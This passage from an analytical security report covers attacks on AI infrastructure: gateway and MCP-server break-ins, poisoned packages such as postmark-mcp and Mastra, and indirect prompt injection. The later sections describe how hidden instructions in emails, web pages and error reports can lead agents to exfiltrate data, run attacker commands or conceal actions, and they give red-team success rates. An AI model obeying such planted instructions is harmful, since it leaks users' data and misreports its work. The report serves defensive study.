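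An attacker may also come across a gateway by chance. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that on 12 June the security company Darktrace detected a cryptocurrency miner on a cloud server named "LiteLLM-Proxy", which had permission to use the models on Amazon's Bedrock service. KBI.Media, apparently describing the same case, says the attacker guessed the password for the server's remote login, which is separate from LiteLLM. The attacker could have gone on to the connected models and cloud systems, but seems to have used only the server's processor.

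### CrowdStrike's server cases from August

CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* describes similar attacks, in which attackers exploited flaws in AI-related server software to mine cryptocurrency and collect sensitive configuration information. At one customer, an attacker installed a cryptocurrency miner. In another case, an attacker sent code containing a malicious MCP configuration to a honeypot.

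The LiteLLM flaw helps explain why an attacker would send a configuration. The settings in a configuration can include a command for starting a connector, so a server that acts on a stranger's configuration lets the stranger choose a program for it to run. Software that blocks uploaded programs might let the configuration through.

The miner shows that an attacker succeeded in a real company's systems, although it could also have run on a server with no AI. The MCP configuration shows that an attacker had prepared something specifically for AI software, but they used it on a decoy, so the case does not show whether the method had worked on anyone else.

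### The Mittwald breach

Mittwald, a German web hosting company, ran an MCP server that connected customers' AI assistants to mStudio, its website control panel. Customers could ask an assistant to do jobs there instead of logging in themselves. On 7 November 2026, Mittwald disclosed that an attacker had exploited a flaw in the server and compromised 56 customer projects.

According to Mittwald's timeline (Cornelißen, 2026), the attacker first tested the flaw on 21 October. From 23 October they behaved like an ordinary customer, created test accounts and tried simple injection attacks, which hide commands in data that a program treats as harmless. On 27 October they registered another account and exploited the flaw within minutes. Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour on 4 November, eight days after the successful attack and two weeks after the first test. It then blocked the first account and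 shut down the MCP server.

The attacker stole session tokens, which a website gives to people who have logged in so that they don't have to keep entering their password. Anyone who copies a token can act as its owner until it expires or the company cancels it. Each token gave access to every project its owner could open, which is especially serious for an agency that looks after many clients' websites. Mittwald cancelled all the tokens and said it had no indication that anyone had published customer data. It said it would tell affected customers individually whether the attacker had retrieved files, databases or mailboxes.

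Mittwald had not explained the flaw by 13 November. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, notes that it could have been in Mittwald's own code or in the open-source MCP software that the company used. If it was in the open-source software, other companies that use it could be affected too.

The attackers returned in the early hours of 12 November, this time through a flaw in Mittwald's company website. Mittwald took the site offline and again shut off access to mStudio as a precaution, but said it had found no sign that the attackers had accessed internal systems. The MCP server stayed offline after the other services came back, and Mittwald directed customers to its command-line program instead.

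Robert Meyer, Mittwald's managing director, said the attacker appeared to have used AI tools. He cited the attacker's speed, since the logs recorded only seconds between some steps that would take a person much longer. Martin points out that Mittwald offered no other evidence and that conventional scripts also let attackers move faster than a person. Mittwald did not immediately respond when Martin asked how it could tell AI tools from scripts, and Cornelißen reports that the company could not clearly distinguish between them.

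The rest of the timeline doesn't strengthen the case that the attacker used AI. Almost a week passed between the first test of the flaw and its successful use, a pace a human attacker could easily manage. The attacker may well have used AI, as many did by late 2026, but these logs aren't enough to establish that. Microsoft was more careful with similar evidence in August. Some of the code in its cases had the tidy structure and explanatory comments often found in AI-generated programs, but Microsoft explicitly drew no conclusion about who or what had written it.

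### Are these just ordinary web-server flaws?

In *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (2026), security engineer Marc David says he thinks the lesson of that breach "is older than AI". David advises companies to treat an MCP server like any other connection between programs, with limited permissions, logging and a review before launch.

There is a lot of evidence for this view. Missing login checks, code injection and stolen session tokens are all old problems, and in the Langflow and LiteLLM cases the attackers sent requests to conventional software around the model and didn't need the model to answer. Fast attacks are not unique to AI either. CrowdStrike looked at flaws of all kinds that had a published working demonstration, and found that 88% of the exploitation it observed in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the demonstration's release.

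What the attackers gained is a better test of whether it matters that these were AI servers. The table distinguishes between gains that many servers could have provided and gains that depended on the server's work with AI.

| Server | Way in | Gains possible on many servers | Gains specific to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, from April 2025 | Code check without a login | Credentials, lasting access, ransomware | None specified |
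| LiteLLM, Microsoft's case | Probably the connector test and a login flaw | Mining, database password, lasting access | Model suppliers' keys and virtual keys |
| RAGFlow | Exposed application, exact flaw uncertain | A login key for later access | Model keys that users entered after the break-in |
| Kestra | Probably a flaw in the login | Mining, secrets of other programs | None described |
| LiteLLM, Darktrace's case | Apparently a guessed password | Mining | None reported |
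| Mittwald's MCP server | Undisclosed flaw | Session tokens, access to 56 projects | None reported |

Investigators reported that attackers gained something specific to AI in only two of the six cases. The true share could be higher or lower, because the sample is small and security companies choose which cases to publish. Still, these cases suggest that many attackers who break into AI servers want the same things they would want from any other server.

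The two exceptions are still important because the attackers did things that general-purpose malware normally would not. The LiteLLM attacker knew which database tables held the keys, and the RAGFlow attacker had studied the program well enough to intercept new keys without interrupting it. Wiz, the company that analysed the Nx data, also ran decoy AI servers for 90 days. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the decoys attracted mining, attacks on LiteLLM, and blind prompt injection, in which an attacker sends instructions to a model without seeing its response. The article concludes that attackers are adapting their methods to AI servers rather than scanning them like any other web service.

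The design of the software also makes old mistakes more dangerous. An online shop has no reason to run a customer's code, so an attacker usually has to find an unusual way to make it do so. Langflow and Kestra, however, run users' code or commands as part of their normal work, and LiteLLM's connector test did too. For these functions, the login may be all that stops a stranger from taking control of the server. Build servers, which compile and test programmers' code, have had the same weakness for years. But many more companies may now use software that runs users' code, including some with little experience of protecting it.

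Earlier systems also concentrated keys in one place. Microsoft recommends treating AI gateways as "Tier-0" secrets stores, and security teams already use "Tier-0" for their most sensitive systems, such as the servers that control everyone's logins. The advice makes sense because a company might consider a gateway minor and let a small project team run it, even though a break-in could expose the keys for every model the company uses.

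CrowdStrike's phrase "not fundamentally novel" describes the flaws well, but it doesn't indicate how much harm they can do. The flaw at Mittwald may turn out to be entirely conventional, but it exposed only the customers who had connected an AI assistant. The company advised customers who had used its MCP server after 27 October to assume that the attacker had compromised their accounts. It told those who had never set up the server that they did not need to do anything.

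## Poisoned and counterfeit AI components

Attackers had to find a flaw in installed software to break into the servers at Mittwald and the companies running Langflow. They can avoid that work if a company installs their code. They can publish an imitation of a component that people want, or take over the real one and release a malicious version. Checking the publisher may catch an imitation, but it won't catch a takeover, because the malicious version has the right name and comes from the right account.

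CrowdStrike's Global Threat Report gives one example of imitation, the email connector postmark-mcp. The best-documented takeover came after the report, in June 2026, when North Korean attackers poisoned Mastra, a popular kit for building AI agents.

### One added line in postmark-mcp

Postmark is a service that companies use to send automated email, such as invoices and password resets. Its MCP server lets an AI agent send messages through a company's Postmark account and look up statistics about them. In September 2025 someone published a copy of the server on npm under the name postmark-mcp. Koi, the security company that discovered malicious code in the copy, says the attacker took the genuine server's code from Postmark's public repository, so the copy could do the same work.

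According to Postmark, it had not yet published its own server on npm, so the name was available. A programmer who looked there for the official connector would have found only the imitation. The publisher also looked respectable. Koi found that he was a software engineer in Paris who apparently used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. The first 15 versions of the package worked properly.

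OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) confirms that the connector turned malicious in version 1.0.16. One new line of code added a blind-copy (BCC) address to every email the agent sent. The connector still sent each message as requested, so the agent received no sign of the change. Recipients couldn't see the extra address, but it appeared in the sender's email logs, where Koi and Postmark told users to look.

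The new line of code in the connector copied only messages that the agent sent through it, although CrowdStrike's description of the connector forwarding "users' emails" could suggest that the attacker had access to whole mailboxes. The copied messages could still do a lot of damage. For example, an attacker who quickly opens a copied password-reset link may be able to take over the customer's account.

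Koi sells software that monitors packages for changes in behaviour, and this software flagged the new version. When Koi asked the publisher for an explanation, he didn't reply, but he deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations, but copies already installed continued to send their users' email to the attacker.

### How many organisations used the counterfeit

Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, and called this a guess. It started with 1,500 downloads a week, assumed 20% were in active use, and treated each of those as a separate organisation. It then assumed each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gave an estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day.

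Only the download figure is a measurement, and it is a poor guide to the number of users. Security scanners and other automated systems also download npm packages, and a single company may download the same package many times. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports a total of about 1,643 downloads. If that is right, the total is little more than one week of downloads at the rate Koi used.

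ThaiCERT reports that the publisher first uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on the 17th, which leaves two days for the 15 harmless versions. Koi, by contrast, describes a tool that can be legitimate for months and become part of a team's routine before it turns malicious. If ThaiCERT's dates are right, few users could have come to trust the package through experience. They probably trusted it more because of Postmark's name.

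Koi says this was the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The case is good evidence that a counterfeit connector can work, but neither Koi nor Postmark gives a number of confirmed victims, so it's weak evidence of how much email the attacker got.

Koi argues that AI makes this kind of attack worse because an agent may use a connector hundreds of times without anyone looking at what it does, and because programmers often install connectors themselves, outside their company's usual checks on suppliers. The second reason is more convincing. Conventional programs also send email unsupervised, and a malicious email library could have copied their messages in the same way. But a company that carefully reviews its email software might not know that one of its programmers has given an AI agent a new way to send mail.

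### Fake AI apps

In 2025, criminals disguised malware as DeepSeek and other AI products. This malware included two programs that CrowdStrike calls SHAMOS and Doshell Stealer, which the criminals also passed off as promotional material for AI projects that didn't exist. CrowdStrike links SHAMOS to a criminal group it calls COOKIE SPIDER and Doshell Stealer to another, BRASH SPIDER.

In one SHAMOS campaign, the attackers used ChatGPT's shared links, which let anyone open a conversation that a user has chosen to publish. These links lead to the real ChatGPT site, so they look much safer than links to an unfamiliar site. The attackers used malicious advertisements to target people searching for help with their Macs and tricked them into running harmful commands.

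CrowdStrike is right to keep these campaigns apart from attacks on AI. A fake DeepSeek installer would work just as well on a computer that had never run an AI program, and the criminals could relabel it as a video game. The counterfeit Postmark connector became a working part of the victim's AI system and misused the access the owner had given the agent. The ChatGPT links are slightly harder to classify because they involve a real AI service, but the attackers only used it to host text where victims would trust it. They didn't interfere with the model or with anyone's account.

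### How attackers took over Mastra

Mastra is a set of open-source JavaScript packages for building AI agents. On the evening of 16 June 2026, California time, attackers used a stolen npm token to publish malicious versions of more than a hundred of these packages in under half an hour.

Penligent's *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack, What easy-day-js Did and How to Respond* summarizes Mastra's incident report on how the attackers got the token. They messaged a current employee from a LinkedIn account they had already compromised, and the employee clicked a suspicious link during a call that followed. Mastra required staff to confirm npm logins with a second factor, such as a code from a phone, but its package settings let anyone with a publishing token skip that step. Mastra has since removed the exception.

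An early analysis by the security company Snyk instead blamed an old login belonging to a forgotten contributor. Mastra's version is more believable because Mastra could ask the employee what had happened. It also fits Microsoft's (2026) description of the group it holds responsible, which often approaches people on LinkedIn and sends them fake links to video meetings. According to *Microsoft Attributes Mastra AI Supply Chain Attack to North Korea* (Palmer, 2026), Microsoft did not explain how the attackers took over the account.

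The attackers added one entry, easy-day-js, to Mastra's list of dependencies, the other packages that npm installs along with it. They left Mastra's own code unchanged. The added package was a counterfeit of dayjs, a date-handling library with about 57 million downloads a week.

Microsoft's timeline shows how the attackers made the new dependency look harmless. About 18 hours before the attack, they published a version of easy-day-js that contained only the genuine library's code. Minutes before releasing the poisoned Mastra packages, they published a second version with a malicious installation script. Mastra's dependency list named the first version but also allowed later compatible ones, and npm normally picks the newest. npm therefore installed the malicious version, even though a reviewer who checked the listed version would have found clean code.

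Reading Mastra's source code on GitHub wouldn't have helped either, because the attackers published straight to npm. The best clue was that a person with an anonymous email address had published this version of Mastra's main package by hand, while Mastra's automated release system had published all the earlier ones.

Microsoft's monitoring recorded the malicious main package at 6:28 pm, within minutes of its release. Mastra learned of the attack at about 8:45 pm. Its staff then temporarily lost access to some of their packages and took until 11:57 pm to deal with all 116 malicious versions they had identified. They removed 110 from npm and marked the other six as unsafe because they could not remove them.

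### What the Mastra malware did

As with Nx, the malicious script ran during installation, so it worked even if the programmer never built or started an agent. Microsoft found that the script turned off the check that confirms a secure connection leads to the right server, then downloaded a second program and ran it out of sight. Penligent says the script then deleted itself, leaving less for investigators to find.

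The second program ran on Windows, macOS and Linux. It copied itself outside the project folder under names that resembled ordinary JavaScript tools, so deleting Mastra didn't remove it, and it restarted whenever the user logged in. It sent the attackers a list of installed applications, the browser history, and the results of a search for 166 browser extensions that hold cryptocurrency. It then regularly contacted the attackers' server for new commands.

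According to Penligent, the security companies JFrog and Socket each took the program apart and found that it recorded which wallets were present without copying their contents, so Snyk's term "wallet stealer" overstates the evidence for theft. The attackers could use this record to send further programs to the machines that looked most profitable. Microsoft saw them do this on some Windows machines, where they installed another backdoor, set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore a system folder, and created a service that gave them full control.

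Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers belonged to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group that mostly targets finance and cryptocurrency. It based this attribution on the attackers' servers and methods, including a backdoor it had seen in the group's earlier campaigns. CrowdStrike blames STARDUST CHOLLIMA, which Microsoft lists as another company's name for overlapping activity, so the two companies seem to agree.

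### How large the Mastra attack was

CrowdStrike's August press release mistakenly says that the attackers put the malicious package into "131 trusted Mastra AI frameworks". Mastra is one framework made up of many packages. Elsewhere, the release gives a headline figure of 131 packages, which is reasonable but only one of several counts.

Mastra and Wiz both report 116 malicious packages published with the stolen token. Microsoft counted more than 140, JFrog 143, and Socket 141 and 145 at different times. Penligent explains that the companies counted at different times and included different things. For example, some included easy-day-js itself, and some included versions that Mastra had already removed. In its first repair, Mastra prepared new versions of 131 packages. CrowdStrike's number may come from that repair, in which case it would reflect the cleanup more than the attack.

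The number of packages matters less than the number of machines that installed them, which nobody has published. *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack* (Likhith, 2026) puts the packages' combined downloads at more than 1.1 million a week, or about 6,500 an hour. At that rate, people would have downloaded fewer than 40,000 malicious copies even if every malicious version had stayed up for nearly six hours. Wiz's figure of 28 million downloads a month would raise that estimate about sixfold. Either way, there would be far fewer infected machines than downloads, because one installation of Mastra downloads several packages and many projects keep to versions they have already tested.

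### Whether the attackers wanted AI

CrowdStrike's release presents Mastra as evidence that AI has become "a high-value target". Likhith gives a good reason for attackers to value an AI framework, which is that programmers who build agents often have keys for model accounts, cloud systems and databases on their machines. The Mastra malware could run any program the attackers sent it, so they could have taken these keys.

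But the malware that investigators recovered searched for cryptocurrency wallets. Microsoft also says the same group had earlier poisoned Axios, a package that JavaScript programs use to make web requests. *AWS Blames North Korean Group for npm Supply Chain Attacks* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business reached a similar conclusion in July, when it linked a North Korean group to Axios and other npm attacks. Axios has no particular connection with AI. A group that steals cryptocurrency has reason to poison any package popular with programmers, and by 2026 some of the most popular ones were for AI.

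The Mastra attack still counts as an attack on AI when judged by whose AI the attackers misused, because the victims were installing Mastra to build their own agents. It shows that AI components are now common enough to be a good way into other companies, though the attackers may not have cared what Mastra was for.

### Projects that run commands when someone opens them

North Korean groups have long tried to get malicious code onto programmers' machines, partly because access to a single machine can be worth so much. CrowdStrike says PRESSURE CHOLLIMA stole $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The theft began when a programmer at the company that provided Bybit's wallet software ran a tampered Python project.

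Another group, FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, poses as recruiters. In 2025 it asked programmers to review or improve a project as a hiring test, and the project installed malicious npm packages. CrowdStrike counted more than 30 of these packages between January and May. They had over 8,000 downloads, which CrowdStrike thinks was probably because other software had included them.

In January and February 2026, North Korean attackers used a version of this trick that required even less from the victim. Their projects ran commands as soon as a programmer opened them in an AI-centred code editor. A project's folder can include settings that make the editor start tasks, such as running a test server, when the folder opens. Some editors first require the user to confirm that they trust the folder, but a programmer who has to finish a job test has a strong reason to do so.

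This campaign is a borderline case of an attack on AI. It used the victim's own editor, which people chose for its AI features. But a job that starts when a folder opens doesn't need a language model, so the same method can work in an editor without one. Attackers may target AI editors simply because so many programmers now use them.

Reports of similar campaigns continued through the year. In July, Antipov's *Открыл проект посмотреть, а компьютер уже работает на Пхеньян* (2026; "Opened a project to take a look, and the computer is already working for Pyongyang") reported that Socket had found 162 malicious items. Socket linked them to Contagious Interview, a name for North Korean attackers known for fake job interviews. By November, a related campaign had poisoned more than 7,600 GitHub repositories, according to The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories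 to Spread Malware* (2026). Both figures count places where attackers put malicious code. They don't measure how many programmers opened it or how many attacks targeted AI.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

Attackers can also reach an AI package through software unrelated to AI. In March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, the security scanner whose code editor extension had been poisoned in February. Many software projects run Trivy automatically before each release. The job that runs it may also have access to the project's publishing tokens, which a tampered scanner can steal.

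LiteLLM, the AI gateway, was one of the projects that used Trivy in this way. Within days, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. LiteLLM's developers suspected that the attackers had got in through Trivy, a general-purpose tool that isn't specific to AI.

LiteLLM was an especially useful package to poison because of the keys it stores. To steal them, an attacker would normally have to find a gateway online and break in, as in the case Microsoft described in August. With a poisoned release, companies install the malicious code on their gateways themselves.

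CrowdStrike gives figures for such attacks in the first half of 2026 under a heading about the AI ecosystem as the next supply chain battleground. A criminal group it calls ALTERED SPIDER compromised more than 300 software packages in one day to collect passwords and get into cloud systems. Malicious npm packages made up 87% of the threats CrowdStrike identified in software registries. Neither figure counts AI packages separately, so both are much stronger evidence of attacks on software supply chains in general than of attacks on AI components.

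### Google's warning about AI coding tools

On 8 September 2026, Google's threat intelligence group warned that AI coding tools had become a main target for attackers. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reports that Google linked the tools' rapid adoption to several large supply chain attacks in 2025 and early 2026.

Google gives two reasons why AI may have made these attacks easier. There are now many more open-source AI components, such as MCP servers, so attackers have more to poison or imitate. AI assistants also help programmers write software faster, and Google thinks this has probably led them to check other people's packages less carefully. The second reason is plausible, but Google doesn't claim to have measured the effect.

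Its main example is UNC6780, a criminal group that has poisoned packages on npm, PyPI and Docker Hub, a registry of ready-to-run software. The group's malware, Dustmaker, steals passwords and tokens, and can take tokens from the memory of the GitHub machines that build and release a project. The group can then publish malicious versions that pass automated checks of where a package came from.

This is more serious than the Nx and Mastra attacks. A strict check could have rejected the packages in both, because the malicious Nx packages lacked the signature of the project's build system, and a person, not the usual automated process, released the poisoned Mastra package. An attacker who works from inside the real release process can get past such a check. Penligent notes in its discussion of Mastra that proving where a package came from does not prove it is safe.

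Dustmaker also adds or changes files in the hidden folders that AI coding assistants keep inside a project. Google says this helps the malware avoid detection because programmers are used to seeing files appear there and rarely read them. UNC6780 also collects logins for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

Google's warning also covers thefts in which AI was clearly what the attackers wanted. A Chinese state group, UNC6508, targeted unpublished AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. In the second quarter of 2026, extortion gangs stole models, prompts and source code from companies in North America and Europe and threatened to publish them unless the companies paid. These thieves needed victims who had built something valuable with AI, whereas the attackers who poisoned Mastra could have used almost any popular package.

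## Instructions hidden in what an AI system reads

Attackers who use prompt injection only have to get a company's AI system to read their text, which may be as easy as sending an email, whereas those who poisoned Mastra's packages needed a company to install their code. CrowdStrike's evidence for this kind of attack is one phishing email, from a source it doesn't name.

### One stream of text

A language model receives its input as one long sequence of text. When an employee asks the scheduling company's email agent to summarise a message, the software around the model builds that sequence from the company's standing instructions, the employee's request and the message itself. The software usually labels each part, and developers train models to prioritise the company's instructions, then the user's, then any in outside material. But the model has only learned this ranking from examples,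 and the software doesn't enforce it. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), labels, separators and written warnings help but do not create a hard security boundary.

A model can't simply ignore every instruction in outside material, because users often want it to follow some of them. An employee might ask an agent to arrange the return of a faulty printer by following the steps in the supplier's email. A safe system would have to find the instructions in that email and decide which to follow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists this problem among the field's open questions.

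*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the attacker defies the model designer's wishes, from prompt injection, in which the attacker defies the user's. Not everyone uses the terms this way. Google describes direct injection, in which the attacker types the text into the system, as a user jailbreaking a chatbot. Indirect injection is the bigger worry for a company whose AI reads email or web pages, because the attacker needs no account and the victim only has to use the AI as usual.

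### How one email could leak customers' details

Suppose an employee asks the scheduling company's agent to deal with the morning's messages. One is from a stranger asking about prices. Below the question, the stranger has added an instruction in white text on a white background, telling the agent to look up recent customers' bookings and send them to another address. The employee would see only the question, but the agent receives both because it reads text regardless of colour. If it treats the hidden instruction as part of its job, it sends the bookings and then reports that it has answered a question about prices.

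This theft works only if the agent reads text that strangers can write, has access to private data, and has a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. The way out can be hard to spot. If the agent's reply includes an image from an outside website, the employee's computer requests that image by its web address, which can contain stolen data.

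Other kinds of harm require less. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. No data leaves the company, but the user misses the deadline. Fooling an AI mail filter requires even less, because the filter only has to misclassify the message it reads.

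### Finding CrowdStrike's phishing email

The phishing email in CrowdStrike's report was an attack of this last kind. Two public accounts from 2025 fit CrowdStrike's description of it.

The better match is an email that an analyst called Anurag described in an analysis dated 24 August 2025, which OffSeq's *New Gmail Phishing Scam Uses AI-Style Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* links to. The email posed as a Gmail warning that the recipient's password was about to expire, according to Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection*. Its source code contained text written like a chatbot prompt, which told an AI to reason in long loops and produce irrelevant points of view. Anurag thought this might distract an AI filter from the malicious links.

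The other candidate is a fake Booking.com invoice from 6 September 2025. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reports that the security company StrongestLayer found hidden instructions in it for language models to classify the message as harmless. The attachment exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in 2022. Anurag's email is the more likely source because its hidden text was meant to confuse the AI, as CrowdStrike puts it, whereas the invoice's was meant to dictate the AI's verdict.

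Neither account shows that the hidden text fooled a filter. The Gmail email also had several conventional features, any of which could have helped it past a filter that used no AI. It came through SendGrid, a legitimate bulk-mail service, and passed two of three standard checks on its sender. Its link led first to a Microsoft address and then to a puzzle that kept automated scanners from reaching the fake login page.

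CrowdStrike's analysts were therefore right to be cautious about how well such techniques work at scale. The press release's slogan, "Prompts are the New Malware", makes the techniques sound much more dependable than they are. A malicious program that runs on one Windows computer will usually run on the next, but a prompt that works on one model may fail on another, or on the same model a minute later.

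CrowdStrike's list of cases under the slogan omits the phishing email, and none of the listed cases used instructions hidden in something an AI was reading. The highlights of CrowdStrike's August 2026 follow-up cover several kinds of attack on AI but name no case of prompt injection.

### Hidden text in later phishing

Laboratory tests suggest that the idea behind these emails can work. *Clouding the Mirror*, a February 2026 study of AI systems that detect phishing websites, found that hidden text could mislead detectors built on models as capable as GPT-5. A defence that combined stricter instructions, a list of trusted sites and checks on the model's answer greatly reduced the attacks' success rate.

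By 2026 attackers were regularly hiding text in phishing emails. Wescott, an engineer at the email security company Sublime, told IT Brew in May about seeing a few dozen distinct cases in one week. The attackers used tiny letters to hide passages about harmless subjects, such as sportswear or a love story, so that an AI filter would classify the email as safe. Wescott added, "We did not see it work."

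Sublime Security calls padding an email with harmless text indirect prompt injection, but the padding doesn't give the model an instruction. Spammers used the same trick against older filters that counted suspicious words. Scholten and Filar (2026) write in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that attempts to get a harmless verdict from AI security tools make up almost all the prompt injection Sublime sees in real attacks. If many of those emails contain only padding, a count of them is a poor measure of how often attackers try to give an AI instructions.

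Scholten and Filar also describe a more elaborate campaign, in which emails contained hidden text that imitated information from a web browser. The text was in the first person, as if an AI were describing its own work, and included a promise to ignore embedded instructions. Scholten and Filar think the attackers wanted the scanner to treat this text as its own reasoning. Sublime's scanner flagged the emails anyway, partly because of the hidden text. Few honest businesses hide fake browser records in their emails, so including them can make an attack easier for a filter to detect.

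Hidden text can have other purposes too. Microsoft (2026) looked for prompt injection by searching emails for a set of invisible characters that can carry messages to a language model. The first version of the search also caught the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, because those emojis contain the same characters. After Microsoft refined the search, detections rose sharply on 9 February 2026, but the emails were phishing messages about money. The attackers were using the invisible characters to get past ordinary filters, an older technique than prompt injection.

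### Instructions on public web pages

Anyone with a website can leave instructions there for AI systems to read. To measure how common this is, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive of the web for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. Many matches came from articles and tutorials about the subject, so they checked the results and were left with 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other databases, which cover internet-connected machines, brought the total to about 15,400 injections. The search would have missed injections with unusual wording, so these are minimum figures.

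Site operators wrote about four fifths of the injections in the web archive. Many wanted to protect their content from AI companies or to detect AI visitors, while others wanted AI systems to recommend them. The most common injection was a request for random numbers. Around 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, so most operators probably copied one another.

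Khodayari and colleagues then tested the injections in 5,200 trials with 13 models that were asked to summarise web pages. Models that received a page as plain text followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time, and smaller models were the most likely to do so. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when models received the page with its structure intact. The structure contained clues that a sentence came from somewhere other than the article, such as a hidden comment.

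Google published the results of a similar search in April 2026. It used its Gemini model to sort the matches and had people check them. Most were pranks, attempts at promotion, or requests that AI systems stay away. A few were meant to steal data or delete the files of someone using an AI assistant. These looked like experiments by individual website owners, and Google thought the file-deleting example it examined was unlikely to succeed. The number of malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the counts, so the rise could be from a very small base.

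Other companies have found signs of more purposeful activity. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that it had for the first time seen an attempt to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint, another security company, found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

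### Attacks that researchers demonstrated

Some examples come from researchers who built the attacks themselves. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were for the employee. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, even if it was unopened, along with confidential documents, and put private data into the web address of an image. The employee's computer would then send the data out when it requested the image. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers were affected.

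A year later, the security company Tenet demonstrated "agentjacking", an attack on AI coding agents through Sentry, a service that collects software error reports. Websites that use Sentry include a public key in their code so that visitors' browsers can report errors, and anyone can use the key to send a false report. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, explains that Tenet made the instructions in its false report look like Sentry's own repair advice. When a programmer asked an agent to fix outstanding errors, the agent fetched the report through an MCP server and ran the attacker's commands with the programmer's full permissions.

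Tenet reported a success rate of 85% with popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and confirmed that the attack could work on more than 100 real targets. Agents ran the commands even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. The rate was probably so high because repair advice does not look out of place in an error report. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with keys that an attacker could use, but this is weaker evidence of danger because an organisation can use Sentry without connecting it to an AI agent. Tenet sells security for such agents, and Muncaster mentions no criminal use of the technique.

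In October 2026, investigators found an instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder. Because someone had planted it on a real machine, it is better evidence than EchoLeak or agentjacking that attackers are preparing such attacks. But the investigators measured its success rates in their own tests, which indicate what the file could do but not what it did to the customer.

### How often injection succeeds

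The security company Gray Swan ran a competition to measure this, with help from AI companies and government institutes in Britain and the United States. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models doing office tasks, writing code or operating a computer. To succeed, an attacker had to make the model take a harmful action and usually hide it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

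Even low success rates matter because attackers can keep trying. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, so attackers did not run out of ideas. At least one participant eventually succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. However, participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A stranger emailing a company would know much less. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks that get only one turn.

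A success rate means little without the number of attempts and the kind of task, as the figures for Claude models below show. The Opus 4.5 figures come from the competition and from Anthropic's results as listed in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder reported those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

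| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Public competition | Each counted separately | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's attack tool | 1 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's attack tool | 100 | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Writing code | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
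| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |

Cheaper models do worse. *INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests published in October, found that attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of runs across 19 models, many of them small. The rate was 41.9% for a lightweight version of Gemini 3.1. An attacker who can't steal anything may still be able to stop an agent from doing its job. Claude Haiku 4.5 was compromised in only 8.4% of runs, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack.

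Low scores can also reflect the choice of attacks. Many standard tests try to make a model abandon its task and print a word such as "HACKED", but an attacker might do better with a request close to the original task. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has to write an announcement for a workshop at 10 a.m. An attacker could ask for the same announcement with the time changed to 11 a.m., which would still look like what the user wanted.

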